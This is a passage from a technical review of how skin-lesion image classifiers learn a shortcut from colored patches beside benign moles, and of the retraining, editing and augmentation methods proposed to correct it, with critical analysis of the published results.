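The same design would fill the missing group. Before a suspicious lesion is removed, a clinician could photograph it, place a colored marker beside it, and photograph it again. The pathology report would then supply the diagnosis for both photographs. The lesion, patient, camera and room are the same, so a consistent difference between the two outputs can only come from the marker. The marker's shadow, reflection and effect on the camera's exposure are real, which removes the main objection to pasted patches. A third photograph, again without the marker, would show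 how much the output varies between photographs taken under the same conditions.

Pairs are also efficient. Only lesions on which the classifier changes its answer count as evidence, and if the marker had no effect, changes in either direction should be equally likely. Suppose that real patches were as harmful as the pasted ones, which changed the answer for about 70% of the malignant lesions. Ten malignant lesions would then yield about seven changes from "malignant" to "benign". The probability of seven changes all in one direction by chance is

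$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{7} \approx 0.016$$

Ten patients could therefore be enough to confirm a large effect. Showing that the rate of changes is below 5% requires 59 malignant lesions with no changes, as calculated earlier, which is still a small study by medical standards.

None of the patch experiments described here used photographs of real malignant lesions beside colored patches. Nauta and colleagues and Dreyer and colleagues pasted patches into images, Bissoto and colleagues covered them, and Reimers and colleagues analyzed a section of the archive in which every patch is beside a benign lesion. The figure of 0.191 is therefore an estimate from edited images that has not been checked against real photographs of this kind.

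### Large multimodal models

Large multimodal models accept images and text and answer in words, so a user can ask one whether a lesion is malignant without training a classifier. For an ISIC classifier, a researcher can count the training images with each combination of artifact and diagnosis. The training data of multimodal models are much larger and often not public, so an outsider usually cannot know which combinations are missing and has to rely mainly on tests of the finished model.

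Janizek and colleagues ran one such test on OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, a small open model. Adding example images with their diagnoses to the prompt had improved the model's results for patients with dark skin but worsened them for patients with light skin. To find out why, they compared the model's internal activity with thousands of English words and medical terms. The terms most strongly linked to malignancy included "tattoo" and "purpura" (purple spots caused by bleeding). The images that best matched these terms mostly showed purple or blue ink.

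They then checked the finding with edited images. An image generator produced close-ups of light and dark skin without any lesion, and they added four purple dots in random places. They measured the change in the log-probability of the word "malignant":

$$\Delta = \overline{\log P(\text{malignant})}_{\text{dots}} - \overline{\log P(\text{malignant})}_{\text{no dots}}$$

The dots raised the probability on dark skin with or without examples in the prompt, but on light skin only without examples.

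The dots imitate surgical ink, so the experiment does not test whether multimodal models treat colored patches as a sign of a benign lesion. The pictures contain no lesion, so the experiment cannot measure diagnostic errors either. A higher probability for one word might not change the model's answer about a real mole. OpenFlamingo also dates from 2023 and is far smaller than the commercial models people are likely to consult in 2026.

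An ordinary classifier has fixed parameters, so one pasting test with enough images measures its response to a patch. The prompted model also had fixed parameters, but its response to the same four dots depended on the examples in the prompt. Janizek and colleagues suspect that ink is distributed differently among the example images of light and dark skin. A hospital that tested such a model with one prompt would have to repeat the test after changing the examples.

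The search through the model's internal activity requires access to its gradients, which commercial providers do not offer. Anyone with access to a commercial model could still paste colored patches beside malignant lesions, as Nauta and colleagues did, and count how often the answer changes, because this test only requires submitting images and reading the model's answers.

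## Retraining with the artifact removed or its influence penalized

The simplest remedy is to drop the images that have patches. Rieger and colleagues did this when training only the final layers of a VGG16 on ISIC. On test images without patches, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for ordinary training on all the images.

Dropping more than 40% of the training images therefore did no measurable harm. The network probably learned little about other lesions from the discarded moles, which would make sense if most of those moles came from the study of children.

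The drawback is that the network learns nothing about patches. In the small model from the theory section, $v$ multiplies a feature that is now zero in every training image, so its gradient is zero and the loss leaves $v$ at its starting value. A real network has no separate parameter for patches. A patch activates features that the network learned for other purposes, such as detecting strong colors or smooth surfaces, and the final layers treat those features as if they belonged to a lesion. The patch could shift the prediction in either direction, and the training loss does not favor either.

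The published figures give a hint for moles. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen malignant image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. About half of the benign images have patches, so

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{all}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{no patch}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{patch}}$$

The classifier trained without patches scored 0.93 on all test images, which implies a score of about 0.98 when the only benign images are moles with patches. The implied score for ordinary training is 0.99. Patches therefore cannot have pushed the predictions of the classifier trained without them much toward cancer. The effect of a patch beside a melanoma is still unknown, because no malignant test image had a patch and Rieger and colleagues did not paste any in.

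### Erasing the patches before training

Nauta and colleagues removed the patches from about 7,200 benign training images, using the same inpainting method as in their tests, and trained a second VGG16 on the modified training set.

This worked almost perfectly for moles. The retrained classifier correctly identified 99.9% of the moles with patches and 99.3% after the patches were erased from the test images, compared with 78.8% for the original classifier on the same edited images. The improvement was only partial for malignant lesions. Pasting in patches lowered the retrained classifier's sensitivity from 0.839 to 0.512, so it recognized about 185 of the 361 lesions instead of 303. This is much better than the original classifier's 0.191, but it is still unsafe to miss about half of the cancers beside a patch.

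This is surprising for a classifier that supposedly never saw a patch in training. The control described earlier makes it unlikely that the patches simply hid important skin. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the output is unreliable because the patches are now unfamiliar to the classifier. This is consistent with its design, since its feature layers were pretrained on ordinary photographs and respond to colored disks whether or not the ISIC images contain any. But unfamiliarity alone does not explain why the probability of malignancy fell for 93.4% of the images, since an unreliable output might be expected to rise about as often as it falls. The patches all resemble each other, though, so they could push the output in the same direction by accident.

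Another possibility is that some patches survived. The masks come from a rule about color, and any patch the rule missed would have stayed in its training image. Every such image is benign, so even a few hundred would preserve part of the shortcut. Someone could check this by looking through the benign training images that have no mask.

The inpainted regions could also have become a new artifact. Only benign training images contain them, so "malignant with an inpainted region" is an empty group, just as "malignant with patch" was. Nauta and colleagues raise this concern but see little evidence for it. Their own control gives some reason to take it more seriously. When they inpainted random ellipses in test images without patches, the two classifiers changed like this:

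| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | −3.2 points | +2.2 points |
| Retrained classifier | −7.5 points | +4.6 points |

Both classifiers shifted toward "benign", and the retrained one shifted about twice as far, as one would expect if it had started to associate inpainted skin with benign lesions. The evidence is weak because it comes from a single pair of classifiers, and the retrained one may have had more outputs close to the threshold. The inpainted regions also can't explain why the retrained classifier did so well on moles whose patches were still in place.

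Nauta and colleagues propose an easy solution, which is to inpaint random regions in malignant training images too, so that inpainting no longer predicts the diagnosis. To test whether inpainting causes the loss of sensitivity, one could also take a classifier trained only on patch-free images and paste patches into its test images. If this classifier lost as much sensitivity as the retrained one, inpainting would not be the main cause.

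With the patches erased, the retrained classifier still correctly identified 99.3% of the moles in the patch images, but only 58.6% of the moles that never had a patch. It also did 20 points better on the erased-patch images than the original classifier, which could rely on patches during training. The retrained classifier must have used something else to recognize these moles, either in the moles themselves or in other traits of the children's study.

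### Penalizing the patch's contribution

Instead of changing the images, one can change the training objective so that the network pays a price for using the patch. Rieger and colleagues call their version of this idea contextual decomposition explanation penalization, or CDEP. It adds a second term to the ordinary loss:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i -\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) \;+\; \lambda \sum_i \sum_S \big\lVert \beta(x_{i,S}) - e_{i,S} \big\rVert_1$$

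The first term is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability. In the second, $S$ is a region of image $i$, $\beta(x_{i,S})$ is that region's contribution to the output, and $e_{i,S}$ is the contribution it should have. Here $S$ is the patch, and $e_{i,S}$ is zero. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and Rieger and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 10,000.

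Contextual decomposition computes the contribution by splitting every activation in the network into a part $\beta$ that comes from the patch and a part $\gamma$ that covers everything else. At the input, the patch's pixels belong to $\beta$ and all other pixels to $\gamma$. Each layer then passes on both parts so that they add up to the layer's ordinary output. At the final layer, $\beta$ is the patch's contribution to each class score.

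Multiplying by weights is straightforward because one can multiply the two parts separately. The ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is harder. The usual rule applies it to $\beta$ alone and assigns the rest of the neuron's output to $\gamma$. Suppose the patch contributes 3 to a neuron and the rest of the image contributes −1. The neuron outputs 2, which the rule splits into 3 for the patch and −1 for the rest of the image.

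The rule can assign zero influence to a patch that lowers a neuron's output. If the patch contributes −3 and the rest of the image contributes 4, the neuron outputs 1 and the rule assigns 0 to the patch, even though the neuron would have output 4 without it. A patch could therefore make a melanoma look benign by suppressing neurons that respond to suspicious features, and the penalty would miss at least part of this effect.

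The penalty also needs a mask that outlines each patch. Rieger and colleagues made the masks with SLIC, a standard segmentation algorithm, and the comparison with light skin described earlier. No single color property distinguished every patch from skin, so they filtered on several in turn, such as saturation and hue.

After training with CDEP, heat maps showed less weight on the patches, especially those whose color was far from light skin. Rieger and colleagues suspect that these are easier for the network to identify. The masks also depend on how far a patch's color is from light skin, so patches close to skin color may have escaped the penalty. This masking method would also be unreliable on dark skin, because healthy skin would be far from the reference color.

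The table gives averages over three runs. F1 combines the share of malignant lesions the classifier finds with the share of its "malignant" outputs that are correct.

| Training | AUROC, no patches | F1, no patches | AUROC, all images | F1, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Patch images dropped | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| RRR | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
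| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

CDEP has the best score in every column, but its lead over dropping the patch images is small. The AUROC differs by 0.01, while the standard deviation between runs was up to 0.006. CDEP might still be clearly better at the task it was designed for, since it trains the network on patches and dropping the images does not. None of the four columns measures this, because the test set contains no malignant images with patches and Rieger and colleagues did not create any.

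RRR, short for "right for the right reasons", is an older method by Ross and colleagues that penalizes the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels inside the mask. This gradient measures how much a tiny change in those pixels would change the output. Rieger and colleagues conclude from RRR's low scores that such a penalty prevents the network from learning relevant features. But the comparison was unequal. RRR has to compute the gradient of a gradient, which takes so much memory that they limited each training batch to 16 images. They also lowered the learning rate to 0.00001, because training failed at higher values, and could not search widely for better settings.

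The low learning rate may account for part of the result. Nauta and colleagues trained their ordinary classifier at the same rate, without a penalty, and reached an AUROC of 0.89 and an F1 of 0.49 on all images. More than half of the gap between RRR and the ordinary classifier in the table therefore appears without RRR, although the two studies differed in other ways. In a simpler experiment by Rieger and colleagues, on handwritten digits with a gray square in one corner, RRR reached 99.0% accuracy and CDEP 97.2%, compared with 60.1% for ordinary training.

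The masks covered only patches, and heat maps indicate that the CDEP network still used rulers as a sign of cancer.

### Training on altered patches

A gradient describes only how the output responds to a very small change in the input. If a network detects patches reliably and gives the same output for a bright blue patch and a slightly darker one, the gradient inside the patch is close to zero. A gradient penalty there would also be close to zero, even though removing the patch could change the output completely.

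Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) show in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* that this weakness is general. They prove, for a simple type of regression model, that a zero gradient at the training points ensures insensitivity elsewhere only if the whole function is very smooth. Strong smoothing also makes it harder for a model to fit the features it should use. In a two-dimensional example with a small neural network, the decision boundary had the right slope at every training point but still curved between them.

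Their alternative is to change the pixels inside the mask during training and require the correct label anyway:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \Big[\, \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \alpha \max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x_i + \epsilon \odot m_i), y_i\big) \Big]$$

Here $f$ is the network, $m_i$ is the mask, $\epsilon$ is a change to the pixels, and the symbol $\odot$ restricts that change to the masked region. No pixel value may change by more than $\kappa$. The maximum picks out the change that does the most damage. Heo and colleagues tried three ways of approximating it:

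- Avg-Ex adds random noise inside the mask and averages the loss.
- PGD-Ex searches for a harmful change in a few steps, each of which follows the gradient.
- IBP-Ex calculates a range that is certain to contain the output for every permitted change, and trains on the worst value in that range. This becomes impractical in large networks.

Random noise is the weakest of these, and Heo and colleagues give a short calculation that shows why. Suppose $D$ irrelevant pixels each equal the label exactly, and one relevant feature equals the label plus noise with variance $1/K$. If one adds noise with variance 1 to every irrelevant pixel, the best linear model gives the relevant feature a weight of

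$$\frac{K}{K + D}$$

With $K = 10$ and a patch of 1,000 pixels, that is about 1%. The noise makes each pixel less reliable, but averaging over the patch cancels it out.

The ISIC test used the images and masks of Rieger and colleagues and a small network that had not been pretrained. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. The last column is the mean accuracy of the two groups without patches, calculated from the figures beside it.

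| Training | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant | Mean without patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 55.9 | 96.5 | 79.6 | 67.8 |
| Group DRO | 72.4 | 63.2 | 64.1 | 68.3 |
| Gradient penalty (RRR) | 67.1 | 99.0 | 63.2 | 65.2 |
| CDEP | 72.1 | 98.9 | 62.2 | 67.2 |
| Avg-Ex | 62.3 | 97.8 | 71.0 | 66.7 |
| PGD-Ex | 65.4 | 99.0 | 71.7 | 68.6 |
| IBP-Ex | 68.4 | 98.5 | 67.7 | 68.1 |
| IBP-Ex with gradient penalty | 66.6 | 99.6 | 68.9 | 67.8 |
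| PGD-Ex with gradient penalty | 69.6 | 98.8 | 70.4 | 70.0 |

Heo and colleagues emphasize worst-group accuracy, which rose from 55.9% for ERM to 67.5% for PGD-Ex with a gradient penalty. They interpret the smaller difference between benign images without patches and malignant images as a sign that the network depends less on the patch. But the last column stays between 65% and 70% for every method, which suggests a simpler explanation, that lower accuracy on malignant images offset most of the gain on benign ones. The best method missed about 30% of the cancers, compared with 20% for ERM. Raising the ERM classifier's threshold would have produced a similar trade-off without retraining. An improvement of two points may remain, but accuracy on malignant images varied by four to seven points between runs.

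CDEP and the gradient penalty had nearly the same worst-group accuracy here, 60.9% and 60.2%, whereas Rieger and colleagues found a large gap. Heo and colleagues attribute CDEP's weaker result to the network's lack of pretraining and to the different measure.

Only group DRO lowered accuracy on moles with patches, by 33 points. This is consistent with the earlier argument that the method gives little weight to an easy group. The classifier may have stopped treating patches as a sign of a benign lesion, but accuracy on this group varied by almost 15 points between runs.

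The study has no malignant images with patches, so the closest it comes to measuring reliance on patches is a test on moles. Heo and colleagues replaced each patch with a uniform, skin-like color and measured the accuracy again:

| Training | Patch present | Patch removed |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-Ex | 99.0 | 62.2 |
| IBP-Ex | 98.5 | 81.6 |
| IBP-Ex with gradient penalty | 99.6 | 82.5 |

All three networks had been trained to tolerate changes to the patch, but each lost at least 17 points when the patch was absent. Without figures for ERM, we can't tell how much the training helped. Nauta and colleagues' original classifier, which had no correction, lost 21 points in a similar test, although it was a different network.

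The training objective may explain the result. Every image with a mask is benign, so the second term trains the network to keep the output "benign" however the patch changes within the limit $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is too small to turn a patch into something like skin, the network can satisfy this term by learning to recognize patches of many colors, which would make the shortcut more robust. Heo and colleagues point out that PGD-Ex can also miss the most harmful change, which would explain why it did worse than IBP-Ex.

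Their experiment with handwritten digits tested masks under better conditions than in ISIC, where only one of the two classes has artifacts and masks. The training images of every class had masks, and each combined a digit with a simple colored pattern that revealed its class. In the test images, the pattern belonged to a random other class. ERM scored 15.1%, PGD-Ex 67.6%, the gradient penalty 72.5%, and PGD-Ex combined with the gradient penalty 96.9%.

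### Correcting the network's activations

A network represents an image as lists of numbers, called activations, and a patch changes those numbers in a characteristic direction. The ClArC ("class artifact compensation") methods by Anders, Weber and colleagues try to find this direction and use it to correct the change inside the network, without retraining on thousands of images.

The first step is to find a direction $d$ that separates the activations of images with the artifact from those without it. A projective version, P-ClArC, then removes the artifact's component from the activations $a$ whenever the network is used:

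$$a' = a - (d \cdot a - c)\,d$$

where $d$ has length one and $c$ is the average of $d \cdot a$ over clean images. Every image then looks equally patch-free along that direction. The augmentative version, A-ClArC, does the opposite. It adds the artifact's direction to the activations of images that lack it, including images of other classes, and fine-tunes the later layers. The artifact then no longer predicts the class. One can also continue training with a penalty on the output's sensitivity along $d$. *Reveal to Revise*, a framework by Pahde and colleagues, arranges such corrections in a cycle: find an artifact, locate it in the images, correct the network, and measure how sensitive it still is.

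Working with directions has an advantage over switching off individual neurons, which only slightly reduced the effect of artifacts when Dreyer and colleagues tried it. One neuron can respond to several things, and several neurons can respond to the same thing, as they note in their overview of earlier work. Directions may separate these things better.

In ISIC, however, it is easy to find the wrong direction. The images with patches show only moles, probably of children, while all the melanomas are in images without patches. A direction found by comparing these two sets would partly represent "benign" and "young skin", and projecting it out would remove medical information. It would be better to compare moles with patches to moles without them, or each image to an inpainted copy of itself.

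A-ClArC is especially relevant to an empty group because it creates the missing combination inside the network, adding the patch direction to a melanoma's activations to represent a melanoma with a patch. The correction therefore works only to the extent that a patch shifts features equally beside moles and melanomas, as the theory section assumes.

### Editing a few weights

In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) change the network's weights directly, using as few as one pair of images. Each pair is an image with the artifact and a copy with the artifact removed.

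At each position in an image, a convolutional layer multiplies a list of input numbers $k$ by a weight matrix $W$. Let $k^*$ be the input that a patch produces. The aim is for the layer to respond to $k^*$ as it responds to the clean copy, while its response to everything else stays the same. The edited matrix is

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}$$

where $C$ summarizes which inputs the layer normally receives, and an optimizer chooses the vector $\Lambda$. For any other input $k$, the response changes by $\Lambda\,(k^{*\top} C^{-1} k)$. This is close to zero if $k$ has little in common with the patch after allowing for the usual correlations between inputs.

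Earlier methods usually edited the last convolutional layer. Yang and colleagues found that the best layer varies, so they estimate how much each layer contributes to the difference between the outputs for the two copies. They edit the layer with the highest estimate, recalculate the estimates, and repeat. On ISIC, they stopped when the accuracy gap had fallen to one point or the edits had lowered overall accuracy by five points.

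They used EfficientNet-B4, a newer network than VGG16, and covered patches by hand with skin from elsewhere in the same image. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the number of cleaned images in parentheses.

| Method | Overall | Clean images | Images with patches | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 79.0 | 61.5 | 87.5 | 26.0 |
| Fine-tuning (10) | 79.5 | 62.0 | 83.0 | 21.0 |
| Fine-tuning (20) | 80.5 | 53.0 | 64.5 | 11.5 |
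| A-ClArC (20) | 79.5 | 54.5 | 59.5 | 5.0 |
| Editing the last layer (10) | 79.5 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 4.5 |
| Editing chosen layers (10) | 80.0 | 61.0 | 62.5 | 1.5 |

Unlike A-ClArC, editing the chosen layers nearly closed the gap and left accuracy on clean images almost unchanged. Cleaning ten images is also far less work than making thousands of masks. The ranking among the last three methods is less certain. All the figures are multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 images per test set, so a three-point difference in the gap would be only six images.

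It is also unclear whether the gap should be zero. The edited network closed the gap by losing 25 points of accuracy on images with patches. A gap of zero is right if the clean images show the same moles with their patches covered, or other moles that are equally hard to judge. But several findings suggest that moles with patches are easier. Heo and colleagues noticed that these images consistently show the lesion at a smaller scale, and the retrained classifier of Nauta and colleagues recognized nearly all of these moles with or without the patch. If the clean images show ordinary moles, a gap of zero could mean that the edit made the network treat patches as a sign of malignancy.

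A classifier can even have a small gap after losing most of its accuracy. Yang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after adding a pattern to half of the images in one class. P-ClArC reduced the gap for that class to 0.23 points, but accuracy on the clean images fell from 94.4% to 16.9%.

None of the ISIC results include malignant images with patches. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, as in ISIC, only one class shows the pattern in training. Yang and colleagues could easily have added the pattern to the other classes, but their comparison covers only images of the class that had it in training.

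They did test such images in an experiment on backdoor attacks, in which an attacker adds a trigger pattern to some training images and gives them a false label. The corrupted CIFAR-10 network assigned 99.94% of the test images with the trigger to the attacker's class. After an edit based on 20 cleaned images, it assigned only 0.26% to that class, compared with about 6% for both ClArC methods. This is encouraging because the test resembles pasting patches onto melanomas. However, the training set contained images of other classes with the trigger, and the cleaned copies came from those classes. In ISIC, all the images with a real patch are benign, so cleaned copies could come only from the benign class.

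### From moles to melanomas

Training with masks or cleaned copies teaches a network to ignore patches beside moles, but the network must extrapolate to ignore them beside melanomas. Let $\delta(s)$ be the change in the log-odds of malignancy that a patch causes for a lesion with appearance score $s$, where a higher score means a more suspicious lesion. A perfect penalty makes $\delta(s)$ zero for every mole with a patch in the training data, but it does not constrain $\delta$ at scores that occur only among melanomas.

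A network could therefore satisfy the penalty and still fail, for example if a neuron becomes active only when a patch and a very suspicious lesion appear together. Training on the labels does not favor such a response. It is more likely to be left over from pretraining or to be a side effect of features that serve another purpose, and neither the labels nor the penalty would correct it. The risk is greater if the moles with patches look unusually harmless, because the melanomas then differ more from the images to which the penalty was applied.

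It probably also matters which layers are corrected. A neuron in an early layer receives input from only a small part of the image, so it responds to a patch in the same way whatever lesion lies further away. A correction there should carry over to melanomas almost automatically. The final layers combine information from the whole image, so a correction that works for patches beside moles may not work beside melanomas. Rieger and colleagues trained only these final layers, which made CDEP fast but left the earlier layers' response to patches unchanged.

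Among these studies, only that of Nauta and colleagues tested a corrected ISIC classifier on both sides. The figures are for the retrained classifier:

| Edit | Average change in probability | Diagnoses changed |
|---|---|---|
| Patch erased beside moles | 0.044 | 0.6% |
| Patch pasted beside malignant lesions | 0.206 | 33.5% |

Anyone who tested only moles would have concluded that retraining solved the problem. As with the original classifier, part of the difference is because moles start with a low probability of malignancy. Raising the log-odds by 2 moves a probability from 2% to 13%, while lowering them by 2 moves it from 60% to 17%. Reporting the change in log-odds for both groups would show whether the classifier responds differently to them.

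The same pasting test would work for CDEP, perturbation training and edited networks. Rieger et al., Nauta et al. and Heo et al. have published their code, so someone could train these classifiers on one set of images and compare their sensitivity on the same malignant lesions with and without a pasted patch.

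## Retraining with pasted or generated images

Artificial images can make up for the missing photographs of melanomas with patches in two ways. The first is to create images of such melanomas and add them to the training data, so that a classifier that treats every patch as a sign of a benign lesion gets them wrong. The second is to create pairs of benign images that differ only in the patch, and train the classifier to give the same output for both. The pairs include no melanomas, so they help only if a classifier that learns to ignore patches on moles also ignores them on melanomas.

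### How CAMEL trains on pairs of moles

Goel and colleagues chose pairs. Their method is called CAMEL, short for "CycleGAN Augmented Model Patching". They had no photographs of the same mole with and without a patch, so they first trained a CycleGAN to produce them. A CycleGAN learns to translate between two sets of images without matched examples. Here, a generator $G$ adds a patch and a generator $F$ removes it. Training combines three requirements:

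- The output of $G$ should look like a real mole with a patch, and the output of $F$ like a real mole without one. For each set, a separate network learns to distinguish real images from generated ones, and the generator learns to make that distinction fail.
- Applying both generators in turn should restore the original image, so $F(G(x)) \approx x$.
- A generator should leave an image unchanged if it already belongs to the target set.

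Goel and colleagues trained for 4,000 passes on only 100 moles with patches and 100 without. Unlike CDEP or inpainting, their method doesn't need outlines of the patches.

They then trained the classifier. Each benign image goes through both generators, which gives one version with a patch and one without. Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the classifier's output probabilities for these two versions, $\bar{p}$ their average, and $p$ the output for the original image. The consistency loss for the image is

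$$L_c = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_1 \,\Vert\, \bar{p}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\Vert\, \bar{p}) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, \bar{p})\Big]$$

The KL divergence is zero when two distributions are the same. The first two terms penalize any difference between the classifier's outputs for the version with a patch and the version without. The third keeps the output for the original image close to the average of those two outputs, so that the classifier also learns to ignore flaws in the generated images.

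Suppose the classifier gives a mole a 2% probability of malignancy with a patch and 30% without. The first two terms add up to 0.085. If the original has no patch and also gets 30%, the third term is 0.061 and $L_c$ is 0.073. The multiplier for this loss rises during training, to 50 in the setting selected for ISIC. With a multiplier of 50, this loss adds about 3.7 to the objective for the mole, ten times the mole's ordinary log loss of 0.36. This strongly pushes the classifier to stop using the patch beside moles, which no reweighting of the original images can do.

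The remaining part of the objective is a class-conditional version of Group DRO. It takes the worst group within each class and averages over the classes. If both classes count equally, this gives on ISIC

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\max\big(\hat{L}_{b0}, \hat{L}_{b1}\big) + \hat{L}_{m0}\Big]$$

where $b$ and $m$ stand for benign and malignant, and 1 and 0 for with and without a patch. Malignant images get half of the weight here, compared with 11% under ERM.

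On Waterbirds, Goel and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter. Using the generated images only as extra training data gave a worst-group accuracy of 76.88%, about four points above ERM, while the full method reached 89.12%. In a separate comparison, they kept the consistency loss but replaced the CycleGAN with standard alterations such as rotations, flips and color changes. The best of these alterations reached 88.54%, against 89.06% with the CycleGAN. On Waterbirds, the consistency loss therefore contributed much more than the realism of the generated images. Goel and colleagues did not repeat these comparisons on ISIC.

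### The assumption of a counterpart

CAMEL's theory assumes that every mole has a counterpart that differs only in the patch, as in the coupled sets described earlier, and that both versions are equally likely to occur. Digits with and without a zigzag are equally likely by construction. In ISIC, the moles with patches probably belong to children in one study and most of the others to adults, so the two subgroups differ in more than the patch.

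Nothing in the CycleGAN's training identifies the patch as the difference that matters. An adult mole with a well-drawn patch still looks unlike the real patch images if the skin, lighting and scale are wrong, so training also pushes $G$ to change those. The requirement to restore the original limits such changes but does not prevent them. If the generators also change the skin, lighting and scale, the classifier learns to ignore the look of the children's study along with the patch. That could remove a second shortcut, but it could also make the classifier less sensitive to signs of age, which are medically relevant.

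Because the original must be restored, after $F$ removes a blue patch from the left edge, $G$ has to put a blue patch back in the same place. It can do so only if the supposedly clean image still records the patch's color and position, perhaps as a faint pattern. The classifier might then be comparing an obvious patch with a hidden one.

CAMEL also risks creating a new link between editing and diagnosis, because only benign images pass through the generators. If generated images have a recognizable texture, a network could learn to output "benign" whenever it detects that texture. The network would then give both versions of a mole the same output, and the first two terms of the consistency loss would be zero even if it still relied on patches in real photographs. The third term counteracts this only for moles that the network doesn't already confidently classify as benign. Passing the malignant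 images through a generator that leaves their patch status unchanged would remove the link.

### CAMEL's result on ISIC

CAMEL reached a worst-group accuracy of 77.45%, compared with 65.59% for ERM. Its accuracy on malignant images rose to 78.86%, which means it correctly classified about 32 more of the 239 malignant test images than ERM did. AUROC was 92.47 for CAMEL and 92.48 for ERM. The worst-group figure again covers only the three filled groups.

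The unchanged AUROC suggests that much of the improvement may come from where the classifier draws the line between benign and malignant. One can estimate what ERM would have achieved with a lower threshold. Suppose its AUROC is 0.99 when the only benign images are moles with patches, the value implied by the figures of Rieger and colleagues. Moles with patches make up 46.6% of the benign test images, so the AUROC against the other moles must be about 0.868:

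$$0.925 \approx 0.466 \times 0.99 + 0.534 \times 0.868$$

If the scores of malignant lesions and of moles without patches follow bell curves of equal width, some threshold gives both groups the same accuracy. With $\Phi$ as the cumulative normal distribution, that accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(0.868)}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.785$$

An ERM classifier with a lower threshold might therefore have matched CAMEL's 77.45% without any generated images. This estimate depends on the shape of the curves, and ERM's actual scores would show whether it is right.

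The AUROC also has a more favorable interpretation. If CAMEL's classifier ignores patches, it loses an easy way to recognize half of the moles, so it could keep the same AUROC only by classifying lesions better. Reporting the AUROC separately for moles with and without patches would distinguish the two explanations.

The result also depends on the criterion used to select the final model. When Goel and colleagues chose it by AUROC instead of worst-group accuracy, CAMEL's worst-group accuracy fell to 66.67%. This was still about 14 points higher than ERM's, which varied by 10 points between runs.

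Goel and colleagues created images for the empty group by cutting patches out of benign images and pasting them onto malignant ones, much as Nauta and colleagues did a year later. But they used these images only to illustrate the method with Grad-CAM heat maps. In the example they show, the ERM heat map is concentrated on the patch, while the CAMEL heat map is concentrated on the lesion, which CAMEL correctly classifies as malignant. They don't report accuracy for the whole set, although they could have computed it just by running the trained classifiers on the images they already had. Their evidence that CAMEL removes the reliance on patches beside melanomas is therefore limited to selected pictures.

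### Why invariance to patches may not carry over

One reason for doubt is that the consistency loss compares probabilities, which hardly change near zero even when the log-odds change a great deal. Suppose a patch lowers the log-odds of malignancy by 5. A mole that the classifier rates at 0.7% drops to almost zero, and the first two terms of the loss come to about 0.002, compared with 0.085 in the earlier example. The same shift takes a melanoma from 95% to 11%. Only moles that the classifier scores as suspicious produce a substantial penalty, and the children's study probably contains few of those.

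Experiments also suggest that networks do not automatically apply what they have learned in one class to another. In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) used images of 49 handwritten Japanese characters. Each training set had 7,864 images, with 4,828 in the largest class and 5 in the smallest. They randomly changed every image in a way that does not affect its meaning, such as by rotating it. Then they measured how much a network's output changed when they applied new random changes to test images.

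The network's outputs were stable for characters with many training images and much less stable for rare ones, although every class had the same kind of rotations. Showing the rare classes more often during training reduced this difference somewhat but did not remove it. The trend also appeared when every class had the same number of original characters and only the number of altered versions differed. Stability therefore depended mainly on how many variations the network had seen within a class.

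None of the 1,843 malignant images in ISIC contains a patch, so the class has no variation in this artifact and is a more extreme case than the rare characters. The comparison is limited because rotation changes every part of a character, while a patch lies beside the lesion and leaves it intact. A network may therefore learn to ignore a patch more easily than a rotation.

Zhou and colleagues propose training a generator on all classes together, without labels, and using it to create more variations of the rare classes. CAMEL trains its generators within one class and applies them to that same class. Also applying a patch generator to malignant images would fill the empty group.

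### Pasting artifacts during training

Pasting is the simplest way to do that. In *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation*, Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski (2023) pasted black frames and rulers, though not patches, onto ISIC 2020 images. Earlier research had linked frames in these images to malignant lesions and rulers to benign ones, whereas Rieger and colleagues found the opposite for rulers in their download. During training, they added frames or rulers to images with a fixed probability, whatever the diagnosis. They copied the rulers from other photographs using outlines and gave each artifact a random size and angle.

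To measure the effect, the researchers inserted the artifact into every test image and counted how often the classifier's answer changed. They used six types of frame for training and five different ones for testing, so that the network could not rely on memorizing them. In these tests and similar ones with glasses pasted onto faces, retraining reduced the number of images that changed class by a factor of between two and more than fifty, with little increase in the error rate.

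This is good evidence that a network can learn to ignore a pasted object. But the artifacts in the test images were also pasted, so the counts do not show how the network responds to real ones. The training set is also harder to design for frames and rulers, because in real images they occur with both diagnoses, while a patch occurs with only one.

### Preventing pasting from becoming a new shortcut

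A network that can detect the hard edges or missing shadows of pasted patches can treat pasted and real patches as two different objects. The table shows how informative each type of patch would be in the training data of Goel and colleagues under several designs. Each figure is the share of malignant images among the training images of that kind.

| Design | No patch | Pasted patch | Real patch |
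|---|---|---|---|
| No pasting | 18.6% | – | 0% |
| Paste onto 48% of malignant images | 10.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Paste onto half of the patch-free images in each class | 18.6% | 18.6% | 0% |
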